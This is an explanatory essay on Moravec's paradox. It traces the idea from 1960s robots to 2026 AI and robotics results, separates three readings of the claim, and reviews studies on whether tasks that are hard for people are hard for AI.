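# Moravec's paradox, and why inferring what people want is easy for people and hard to program

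## What does Moravec's paradox say?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find effortless have been hard to build into machines, while some that people find hard have been easy. By the mid-1960s a computer could play a good game of checkers, but robots of the following decade could barely cross a room. The paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who stated the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

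Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to get them to perceive and move as well as a one-year-old child. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the passage at length, including the lines just before this claim, which show that Moravec was partly defending his fellow roboticists. He recalled that in the early 1970s, some of the people behind successful reasoning programs suspected that robots performed badly because of the kind of researcher who went into robotics. He likened this to the snobbery of theorists towards experimentalists in physics. By 1988, he thought there had been enough demonstrations to show that the roboticists had the harder problem. He also gave an evolutionary explanation, that animals have had about a billion years to get good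 at perceiving and moving, while people have had very little time to get good at abstract thought.

### The machines Moravec had in mind

Reasoning programs did well almost from the start. In 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program that found proofs in mathematical logic. Minsky (1982) recalled in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that college students found the same problems quite hard, and that a few of the program's proofs were rather novel. Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 other programs were proving geometry theorems and solving calculus problems.

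Then researchers attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. A computer receives a camera picture as a grid of about a million numbers, each giving the shade or colour of one point, with nothing to mark where a teacup ends and the table begins. The first programs worked with a simpler scene, bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop. Moravec (1984) writes in *Robots That Rove* that even there, computers more powerful than those that had managed chess and calculus found and gripped a block only sometimes, with luck. The best of these programs took hours to pick up a few blocks, and Moravec rated them well below a six-month-old child.

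Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI built around 1970, had the same imbalance. Its planning program, STRIPS, worked from a list of basic actions, each with preconditions that had to hold before the robot could take it and consequences that would hold afterwards. Told to push a block off a platform, STRIPS could chain these actions into a plan. The robot has to be on the platform to push the block. It can get there by driving up a ramp, and a wedge against the platform would serve as one, so it should first find a wedge and push it into place. As late as 1984 Moravec called this planner unmatched. But Shakey's vision coped only with clean walls and a few large smooth objects, and took about an hour to find one block and one ramp. The robot carried out the ramp plan only in separate pieces, never in a single run. Moravec reports that Shakey's creators cared mainly about the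 logic and left vision and motor control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates.

Moravec's work on his own robot, the Stanford Cart, had the opposite priorities. A large computer steered the Cart by remote control, using pictures from a television camera to locate obstacles in three dimensions. The Cart moved one metre at a time, waiting about 15 minutes between moves while the computer worked. It crossed a large room in twenty moves over five hours, which was also how long its batteries lasted. By 1984, a successor, Neptune, could make the crossing in under an hour.

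The gap was still there in 1991. By then, Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the top hundred players in the world, but someone had to type in the moves. Moravec judged that a robot able to find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would be complex and unreliable.

### Newell, Minsky, Brooks and Pinker

Others had the idea too, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Newell called it a myth in a 1983 history of the field, five years before *Mind Children*. He wrote that between about 1955 and 1965 researchers had split into people who built systems for recognising patterns and people who built systems for solving problems. The problem-solvers thought recognition intellectually shallow. According to Newell, this split produced the myth that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals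 were very hard. He did not argue the point at length. Neither he nor Moravec was neutral, because they came from opposite sides of the split, Newell having co-written the 1956 theorem-prover.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, came to the subject by trying to build a robot that could play with children's blocks. In "Easy Things Are Hard", a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes how he, Seymour Papert and their students spent several years in the late 1960s on a mechanical hand, a television eye and hundreds of small programs to connect them. The eye had trouble recognising the hand, so they added programs that used touch to check the eye's output. They also had to stop the robot from taking its next block out of the tower it was building. No adult would think of this as difficult, but Minsky thought that it took thousands or perhaps millions of little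 processes, and that nobody knew how human minds manage it. He concluded that, in general, "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, wrote that early AI researchers identified intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. Telling a coffee cup from a chair did not count, since four-year-olds can do it. In the 1980s Brooks set out to build robots that sensed and acted without reasoning. The paradox's slogan came from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 1994 that the lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard." He predicted from this that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members should worry about their jobs, while gardeners, cooks and receptionists were safe for the time being.

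### Three claims under one name

The receptionist is an odd member of Pinker's list if the paradox is about seeing and moving. Most of what makes a good receptionist has little to do with either. At least three different claims go by the name of Moravec's paradox:

- (a) Across tasks in general, what is hard for people is easy for machines, and what is easy for people is hard for machines.
- (b) Perception and movement in particular are harder to build than reasoning.
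- (c) People misjudge the complexity of what they do without effort, so being able to do a thing does not mean being able to specify it.

Pinker's slogan and the paradox as most people now repeat it are both versions of (a). Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, explains that testing this claim would require choosing a sample of tasks, scoring each one for how hard it is for people and how hard for AI, and plotting the scores against each other. On this reading, the paradox is a claim about a correlation, and the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the sample.

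Moravec's sentence about checkers and one-year-olds fits (b) better. In 1991 he stated it outright: "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting." He roughly estimated that an average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning like chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He also counted common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem-solving among computers' weaknesses, so even the skills he considered hard for computers were not all physical.

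Claim (c) is Minsky's and is about people. In the 1982 essay he remarked that we marvel at where Beethoven's ideas came from but never ask where our own come from, though we know "as little—maybe less" about ordinary thinking. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, treats this failure to notice how little we understand our own thinking as a reason AI researchers keep predicting success too early. Mitchell cites Herbert Simon, who held that "everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", which is the time it takes to recognise your mother. Simon felt free to leave out such recognition because it takes no effort.

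The claims can fail separately. A task that neither people nor machines can do is evidence against (a) but is irrelevant to (b). If engineers trained a robot on enough examples that it walked as well as a person, that would be evidence against (b), but (c) would still hold, because the engineers still could not write down how they walk. (c) implies that a skill will be hard to write out as rules, which is how most programs were made in Moravec's day, but not that it will be hard for every kind of machine. A program that learns from examples might avoid the problem.

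### Tacit knowledge

The idea behind (c) predates the robots. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but cannot put into words. You can pick an acquaintance's face out of a crowd, but you would struggle to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Gurevich and Blass give an example from grammar. In English, one has *a* cold, *the* flu, or just influenza. Native speakers get this right every time, but very few could state a rule for it, and there may be no rule, only a habit of usage.

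The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and applied it to employment. To automate a job in the ordinary way, a programmer has to write down the procedure, which isn't possible when the people who do the job cannot state it.

AI researchers met the problem in expert systems, where (b) would not have led them to expect it. These programs, in which companies invested heavily in the 1980s, reasoned from rules that human specialists supplied. They made diagnoses and similar professional judgments without cameras or limbs, and they turned out to be brittle. Mitchell's explanation is that the specialists relied on common sense without knowing it, so they left it out of the rules. Moravec's example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because no doctor would think to mention that patients are alive.

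So people rely on tacit knowledge when they reason, as well as when they walk and grasp things. Some writers still treat it as part of Moravec's paradox. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which scores jobs by their exposure to AI, lists it as one of four components of the paradox, along with the evolutionary explanation, the abundance of training data and the efficiency of brains compared with neural networks. That is reasonable for building an index, but it blurs the difference between a claim about which machines are hard to build and a claim about what people can say about their own abilities.

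### Telling that a friend is annoyed

A woman texts a friend to reschedule their dinner for the third time. The friend answers "Fine." The woman sees at once that her friend minds, and apologises.

Suppose the woman tries to write down how she knew. She might start with the rule that a one-word reply means annoyance. But this friend also sends one-word replies from meetings, and another friend never sends anything longer. After the first postponement, the same "Fine." would have meant that postponing was fine. So, as with Minsky's tower of blocks, the rule needs more conditions. They would have to cover the friend's habits, what the friend is probably doing at that hour, and how many postponements are too many between these two people, and the last of these would need a rule of its own. The woman took all of this into account in a second or two and could not have listed it beforehand.

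Her skill involves almost no movement or perception, since the whole exchange is a few typed words that a computer reads easily. Claim (b) therefore gives no reason to expect trouble in programming it, but claim (c) does. Gurevich and Blass use a similar case, a customer whose laptop arrives late and damaged just when she needs one. They write that a human agent would quickly realise she is upset, and that a company's chatbot should too. They class this as fast thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for thought that runs automatically and with little sense of effort. Mitchell borrows another example, charades, from the psychologist Gary Marcus. This easy party game requires acting, language and theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

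Social inference is working out what others believe, want or intend from what they do and say. Noticing the friend's annoyance is only the first half of it. The a second half is working out what she wanted and didn't get. She may have wanted that particular evening, more notice, or some sign that the dinner mattered, and an apology that suits one of these can miss the others. She may also just be in a bad mood, and deciding when to discount someone's behaviour for that reason could well rest on knowledge that is just as tacit.

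A programmer who wanted a machine to make this inference would have to specify what it should produce, mostly in terms of preferences, policies and reward functions. A preference ranks one thing over another, as when the friend would rather eat on Thursday than on Friday. A policy describes what an agent, meaning anything that acts, does in every situation. The friend's policy includes her reply to the third postponement and the reply she would give to a tenth, even if a tenth never happens. A reward function formally represents preferences by giving each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. If, after the third postponement, answering "Fine." gets a 3 and complaining gets a 1, the friend would rather let the matter pass than complain.

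For a situation *s* and an action *a*, a policy π gives the action π(*s*), and a reward function *R* gives the number *R*(*s*, *a*). Other people can observe some of the friend's policy, one situation at a time, but nobody can observe her reward function. The woman with the phone saw a single value of π and had to guess something about *R* before she knew what to apologise for.

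## Does the pattern still hold?

The chess machines of 1991 needed someone to type in the moves, and people and machines still divide the work in much the same way. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models to control robots, pointed out in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not write the answer down with a pencil. Over the next year, AI went well beyond olympiad problems. Robots also improved a lot, but much less evenly.

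### Reasoning

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open mathematics problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after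 releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Mathematicians had not solved these problems, so a success rate of one in eleven is a better result than it would be on school exercises. In September an internal OpenAI model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counted this as only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

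Later in October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems are hard. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition proposes values for three of the variables, and at least one of the three has to be right. Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. There were faster methods, but their exponents still grew in proportion to *n*, and the hypothesis was that this is unavoidable. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent, written *o*(*n*), becomes negligible next to *n* as *n* grows. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens (fragments of words) of output, and the result has a computer-checkable proof.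 OpenAI announced an independent refutation on 26 October.

As far as is known, neither company's result gives anyone a faster way to solve real puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The models did the kind of abstract reasoning that Moravec thought people had only recently begun to be good at.

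Paid work on a computer is a broader test than mathematics. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in results Anthropic released with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best agent still fails at more than half the projects, though none of them requires a body. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, thinks that AI often fails at knowledge work because nobody gave it enough context. If so, these failures resemble those of expert systems that lacked common sense more than those of robots that drop things.

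### Getting around

The Stanford Cart took five hours to cross a room. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* gives the previous year's time as 21.5 seconds. The improvement over 1,500 metres was larger, from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22 seconds, about a minute faster than the human record. But the robots had trouble stopping. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes several of them, including the champion, crashing into a padded barrier after the finish line. Staff ran over with fire extinguishers, and almost all the robots were taken away on stretchers.

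Staying upright is better evidence of intelligence than speed, which is weak evidence because motorcycles have long been faster than people. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids walk using learned controllers, which engineers train in simulation and then transfer to the real robot. Older humanoids relied on classical control methods. Machines therefore increasingly learn to walk without anyone writing down how, which counts against claim (b), that perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning. But a running track is flat and predictable. Biswas also said that fully functioning humanoid robots do not yet exist, and that a humanoid is the best choice for very few jobs.

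Driving is a sensorimotor skill that machines already perform commercially, on streets with pedestrians and other traffic. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) describe self-driving cars as widely deployed and rate navigation as the most mature of the robot abilities they studied. Mining companies run thousands of autonomous trucks, and wheeled robots deliver restaurant meals in several cities, though the delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Most of these machines still operate only within a limited area, and people monitor some of them. Judging whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers requires comparing their crash rates per mile on similar roads, because commercial use alone does not establish that they are.

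Rivière and Denain attribute the success of robot navigation to its tolerance for error. A robot can safely cross a room ten centimetres off course, but it can't be that far off when reaching for a glass. A vehicle also has few controls, mainly steering, acceleration and braking, so much of the difficulty in driving is seeing what is on the road. The breakthrough in computer vision helped most with that part. Moravec treated perceiving and acting as one hard problem, but robots have since improved much more at navigating around objects than at handling them.

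### Handling things

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "robot olympics" of everyday chores that he thought current methods could not do, such as going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Each of the five events had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence attempted the events with its existing model, π0.6, after training it further on each task, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots completed gold tasks in three events and silver tasks in the other two.

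But they were not consistent. On average they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence did not publish the number of attempts, so it is hard to know how much to trust the exact figures, but most adults would expect to succeed at nearly all of these chores. The robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, and suspect that it had learned those particular locks.

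Their review, from February 2026, covers robots from many companies. These are some of the best results in it, together with the olympics average:

| Task and company | Success rate | Speed against a person | Evidence from new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items in warehouses (Amazon and others) | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to a person's for Amazon's robot | Varied items, but a workplace designed around the robot |
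| Folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% on more than 850 napkins in 24 hours | About 60% | Folded in a lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | About a fifth on simple items such as towels | Folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Sorting packages (Figure) | About 95% over one uncut hour | About a quarter | None |
| Threading shoelaces (ByteDance) | 83% | About a fifth | None |
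| Folding jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | A tenth or less | None specific to jeans |
| Robot olympics average (Physical Intelligence) | 52% | About a fifth with the key | None for the key |

DYNA has the best evidence of sustained work. Besides the napkins, its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% meeting the quality standard. Napkins and towels, though, are flat rectangles that vary little. Success rates are lower for clothes, and several other household tasks are further behind. Rivière and Denain found no general-purpose robot that had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish, cooked pasta or made a salad. The closest any robot came to assembling IKEA furniture was at Berkeley, where one held planks of a single type in place while a person drove all the screws.

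Later in February, Physical Intelligence published results from two workplaces. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the company's model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse and ran a robot at a laundry without human help 92% of the time. The second figure measures time without human help rather than success rate, so someone had to take over for about five minutes in every hour. That is good progress in a working laundry but would be a nuisance at home.

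### Why videos are weak evidence

The public sees these robots mostly on video. Newman warns that a clip might show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid what the robot cannot do, with cuts to hide pauses and failures. Rivière and Denain found bedroom-tidying footage that ran at up to ten times its real speed, and a film of a household robot watering plants that did not appear to be acting on its own. Most demonstrations also take place in the setting where the robot trained. Figure's uncut hour of package sorting is therefore better evidence than a short, edited clip.

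Even an honest video of a robot succeeding once doesn't show how often it succeeds, which can depend on small details. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*, a Physical Intelligence researcher recalls an early air fryer experiment in which the robot succeeded 5% of the time. She spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions, and the rate rose to 95%. The company could have filmed a success before or after the change, and viewers could not have told which it was.

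Public competitions are harder to stage-manage. Newman watched a handful of videos from the Beijing games and saw some impressive feats and many spectacular failures. The games had nine practical scenarios, including housework, industrial work and emergency rescue. In one, robots had 30 minutes to plug in, charge and unplug three vehicles. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) gives race times to a hundredth of a second but omits success rates for the practical events, which would be more useful for judging the paradox.

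### What makes a shirt hard to fold

In 2024, Physical Intelligence said that jobs such as folding a shirt require solving some of the hardest engineering problems ever conceived. The claim stops sounding exaggerated once one considers what the job involves.

A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman. Some robot hands match it in some respects, and one type has 27 independent movements, but none combines its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. Companies have fitted thousands of tiny touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but the sensors do not withstand heavy use. A person pinching the hem of a shirt can feel whether they are holding one layer or two. A robot without touch has to work this out from camera images, often with its own gripper blocking the view.

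Cloth is also hard for robots to handle. Six numbers can describe a rigid block's position and orientation, but a shirt needs many more because every part of it can bend separately. Some of the shirt is usually hidden under the rest, and pulling on a sleeve also moves the collar. Newman notes that floppy material can shift suddenly and that the robot may have to react at once. The shirt's starting state can add to the difficulty. Physical Intelligence's robots could fold dress shirts only if someone had already buttoned them, and an inside-out T-shirt took them about twenty times as long as it would take a person.

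Finally, small mistakes add up. If folding a shirt takes twenty movements and each goes right 99% of the time, the whole fold goes right only about 82% of the time, unless the robot can notice and correct mistakes. People constantly do this by smoothing out a crease or shaking the shirt and starting again, and hardly notice that anything went wrong. Rachman, Lemon and Brady do a similar calculation for a working day in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026). A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% right still makes 100 mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

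### Hands or controllers?

As a claim about intelligence, Moravec's paradox concerns only the controller, the program that turns what the sensors detect into movements. Clumsy hands can also make a robot fold shirts badly, just as thick mittens would make an intelligent person fold them badly. Researchers can test how much of the difficulty comes from the controller by keeping the robot the same and changing the program.

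Physical Intelligence did something close to this in the robot olympics. For comparison, it took an ordinary model trained on images and text and trained it further on the same tasks, but without the broad training on robot data that π0.6 had received. This version never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for π0.6, a difference that grippers cannot explain.

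Holson had expected hardware to matter more. He thought spreading peanut butter and wiping glass would require a sense of force, and handling keys and socks would require hands with many fingers. In a statement reprinted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he wrote that he was "wrong on all those counts", because the robots had done the tasks with only cameras and pincers.

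Hardware limited the robot on two of the gold tasks. In one, it had to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, but its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. In the other, it had to peel an orange, which it could do only with a tool that the rules did not allow. A better controller would not have helped with either task, so they are not evidence for the paradox in the sense that matters here. The causes of the failures on the remaining tasks are harder to identify. A robot that loses its grip on a key might need a better controller or a way to feel the key slipping. One way to find out would be to have a skilled person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person nearly always succeeded, the hardware would be good enough and the controller would be at fault.

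Another test is whether a robot's skills carry over to new surroundings. If it can load the dishwasher in the kitchen where it trained but not in a similar one next door, the problem is probably its controller, since its hands are the same in both. Rivière and Denain consider poor transfer the main obstacle to wider use. Folding and tidying have carried over to unfamiliar homes, but they found almost no tests of transfer for the other household tasks. Training controllers broadly seems to be the most promising remedy, although there is far less robot data than text. In a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, a broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks as models trained for a single task.

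## Is the pattern real, or an effect of which tasks get noticed?

Proving theorems and folding shirts are a striking pair of examples, but they weren't chosen at random. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on.

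### The tasks nobody talks about

Narayanan sorts tasks into four cells, by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Judging how bright an image is and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both, and programmers handle thousands of tasks like these without remarking on them. Predicting share prices, spotting hit songs and reading undeciphered ancient scripts are hard for both, and they get little attention because there is little progress to report. The other two cells fit the paradox. Playing football is easy for people and hard for AI, which makes it a good research goal, since people show that it can be done. Web search makes a good product because searching the web is hard for people and easy for AI. Anyone who looks only at these two cells will conclude that people and AI have opposite strengths.

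An earlier version of the argument, from an online forum, attributed the pattern to memory rather than research priorities. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. Nobody remembers a computer adding 2 and 3, or failing to forecast a war, because both are expected. A computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up a pawn is much more memorable. On this view, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether it is easy or hard for computers.

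Neglect of this kind can have a large effect. Take 10,000 tasks, with 2,500 in each cell. Knowing that a task is hard for people is then no help in guessing whether it is hard for AI, so the correlation is zero. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always match, and −1 that they are always opposite.) Now suppose that people overlook 90% of the tasks in the two dull cells:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
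|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 2,500, of which people notice 250 | 2,500 |
| Hard for people | 2,500 | 2,500, of which people notice 250 |

Half of the tasks are hard for people and half are hard for AI, both before and after, so the correlation has a simple formula:

$$r = \frac{\text{matches} - \text{mismatches}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

A match is a task that is easy for both people and machines or hard for both. At first there are 5,000 matches and 5,000 mismatches, and *r* is 0. Afterwards 500 matches and 5,000 mismatches remain, and *r* is (500 − 5,000)/5,500, or about −0.82. Someone who saw only those 5,500 tasks would think the paradox almost always held.

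The same neglect can reverse a real relationship. If 7,500 of the 10,000 tasks were matches, the true correlation would be 0.5, and overlooking 90% of the matches would turn it into −0.54. Milder neglect has a smaller effect, and overlooking half of the matches in the original example gives −0.33. Nobody has measured how much people overlook, so the arithmetic proves only that selection could produce the whole pattern.

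There are signs of selection in practice, though. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts cover only the problems on which its model made progress, about one in every eleven it attempted. The rest are still hard for both people and AI. Sometimes researchers select on purpose. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that benchmark builders often choose tasks that current models fail, which biases any comparison with human scores.

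It is also unclear which tasks should count as hard. One reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where Narayanan's essay appeared, complained that Narayanan had mixed up tasks that are difficult to learn, slow to do, or unpleasant. Football takes years to learn, while searching the web is slow but easy for anyone who can read. If the reader is right, Narayanan put both of these examples in the wrong cells.

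### Scoring every job in America

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, by Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics, uses a US Department of Labor database of over 19,000 tasks from more than 900 occupations. Nobody chose these tasks because they interest AI researchers. The database still leaves out tasks that are too easy or too hopeless for an employer to pay for, but it covers far more than the usual examples.

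Schaal had three AI models (GPT o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) score the tasks on training data, tacit knowledge, brain efficiency and how much trained workers vary in performance. The last factor stands in for the evolutionary explanation. Each score was 0, 1 or 2, with 2 for the most automatable. Schaal averaged the scores across factors and models, and counted an occupation's core tasks double. Management, science and engineering jobs came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least. Online merchants were near the top, and riggers and power-line installers were near the bottom. The results correlated at 0.72 with an earlier index by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 and human raters judge whether a language model could halve the time a task takes.

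This is much what Moravec would have predicted, but it doesn't test the paradox, because no machine attempted any of the tasks. AI models produced the scores, and Schaal had explained the theory in the prompt. He wrote that large differences between workers suggest that evolution has not optimised people for a task, which may make it easier to systematise. He also included an instruction to give a 0 for brain efficiency to tasks that need significant physical manipulation, with plumbing repairs as an example. A model that followed these instructions would rate plumbing as hard to automate however good plumbing robots were. The correlation of 0.72 is therefore between two sets of ratings, neither of which records what AI has done. Gemini also produced scores for only about 60% of the tasks.

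The scores for tacit knowledge have a separate problem. The prompt ties tacit knowledge to seniority, so anything an entry-level worker can do by following clear procedures counts as needing very little of it. Polanyi's idea was much broader, and a waiter who notices that a customer is upset is using tacit knowledge even on his first day.

### Counting zeros

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, did have machines attempt the tasks. They wanted to know whether participants in online economics experiments could get AI to do the work for them. They gave 23 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight of the simple, tedious tasks that economists use to measure effort. Each model tried each task 20 times, working from a screenshot.

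| Task | What the participant does | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Number pairs | Find the two numbers in a grid of 16 that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Letter decoding | Use a key to turn seven digits into letters | 94.1% |
| Sequences | Give the next number | 90.0% |
| Distorted text | Type out 12 warped letters and digits | 77.4% |
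| String entry | Copy nine symbols and spaces exactly | 37.0% |
| Counting zeros | Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Sudoku | Complete a six-by-six grid | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues see something like Moravec's reversal in these results, since economists have traditionally thought of addition as more demanding than counting zeros. The copying task supports this reading, since most people could copy nine symbols without thinking. Sudoku, the models' worst task, doesn't support it, because plenty of people find it hard too. The study has no human scores, so any correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for the models would depend on guesses about how hard people find each task.

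The test conditions may have caused some of the failures. The models had to read everything from an image, and the researchers marked an answer wrong if the reasoning and answer together took more than 2,048 tokens, which is not much for a Sudoku. Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The best model for each task got 85% on Sudoku, 85% on counting zeros and 75% on string entry.

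### Exam questions

Exams have the human scores that Belotti and colleagues lacked, because examiners record how candidates do on each question. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on more than 4,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the two sections of the SAT, the American college admission test. They ranked the questions by difficulty for the models and compared this with their difficulty for students. The correlations were all positive but weak: 0.13 for medicine, 0.30 for SAT reading and writing, 0.31 for the Cambridge tests and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. They would have been negative if people and AI had opposite strengths on exam questions.

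Almost no questions were easy for students and hard for AI. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, most of the models failed no more than 1.3% in any of the exams. Questions that were hard for students and easy for AI were common. Over 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest, compared with 76% of the medical exam as a whole. This doesn't seem to favour the paradox, because the hardest questions for students were also slightly harder for the models. In SAT mathematics the difference was larger, 32% against 55%.

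The correlations are probably so weak partly because the models scored so high, and questions that nearly every model gets right can't be ranked by how hard they are for models. Li and colleagues also left out SAT reading and writing questions that depended on figures. Exams in general involve little perception and even less movement.

Other comparisons give a similar picture, with some exceptions:

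- **Children.** Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, compared models that accept images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Tasks that were harder for the children tended to be harder for the models, especially the more capable ones. Agreement on individual questions was weaker. The children did relatively better at addition and the models at fractions.
- **Text tasks.** *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language.
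- **Word puzzles.** In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed some words that people found easy, such as "data" and "papa", over 92% of the time.
- **Marking.** *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI marking of short answers, found that agreement between human markers did not predict how well the models would do.

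Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found the least agreement between human and model difficulty. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, they used results from thousands of models on six sets of questions, and most of their human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with difficulty for the models. Answer length, for instance, correlated at 0.56 in one set of mathematics problems and at −0.28 in a set of questions from many subjects. But answer length and school grade are only stand-ins for difficulty. Kordi and colleagues did not have records of how often people got each question right, so their results are weaker evidence here than those of Li and colleagues.

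Tan and colleagues' study is the only one of these that tests much perception, and its results do not divide neatly into perception and reasoning. All the models scored close to chance at mental rotation, which means telling whether a shape is a rotated copy of another or its mirror image. But even the best models also struggled with matrix puzzles, which involve working out the missing piece of a pattern. Such puzzles are common in intelligence tests, which were one of Moravec's two examples of what computers could do comparatively easily.

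### Harder within a field, easier across fields

In software, what is hard for people matches what is hard for AI much more closely. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, which ranged in length from a second to many hours, and then had AI models attempt them. The longer a task took people, the less often the models succeeded. The logarithm of the human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate.

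They summarised each model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. If a task takes people a time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, its chance of success is roughly

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons in other fields. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. For operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

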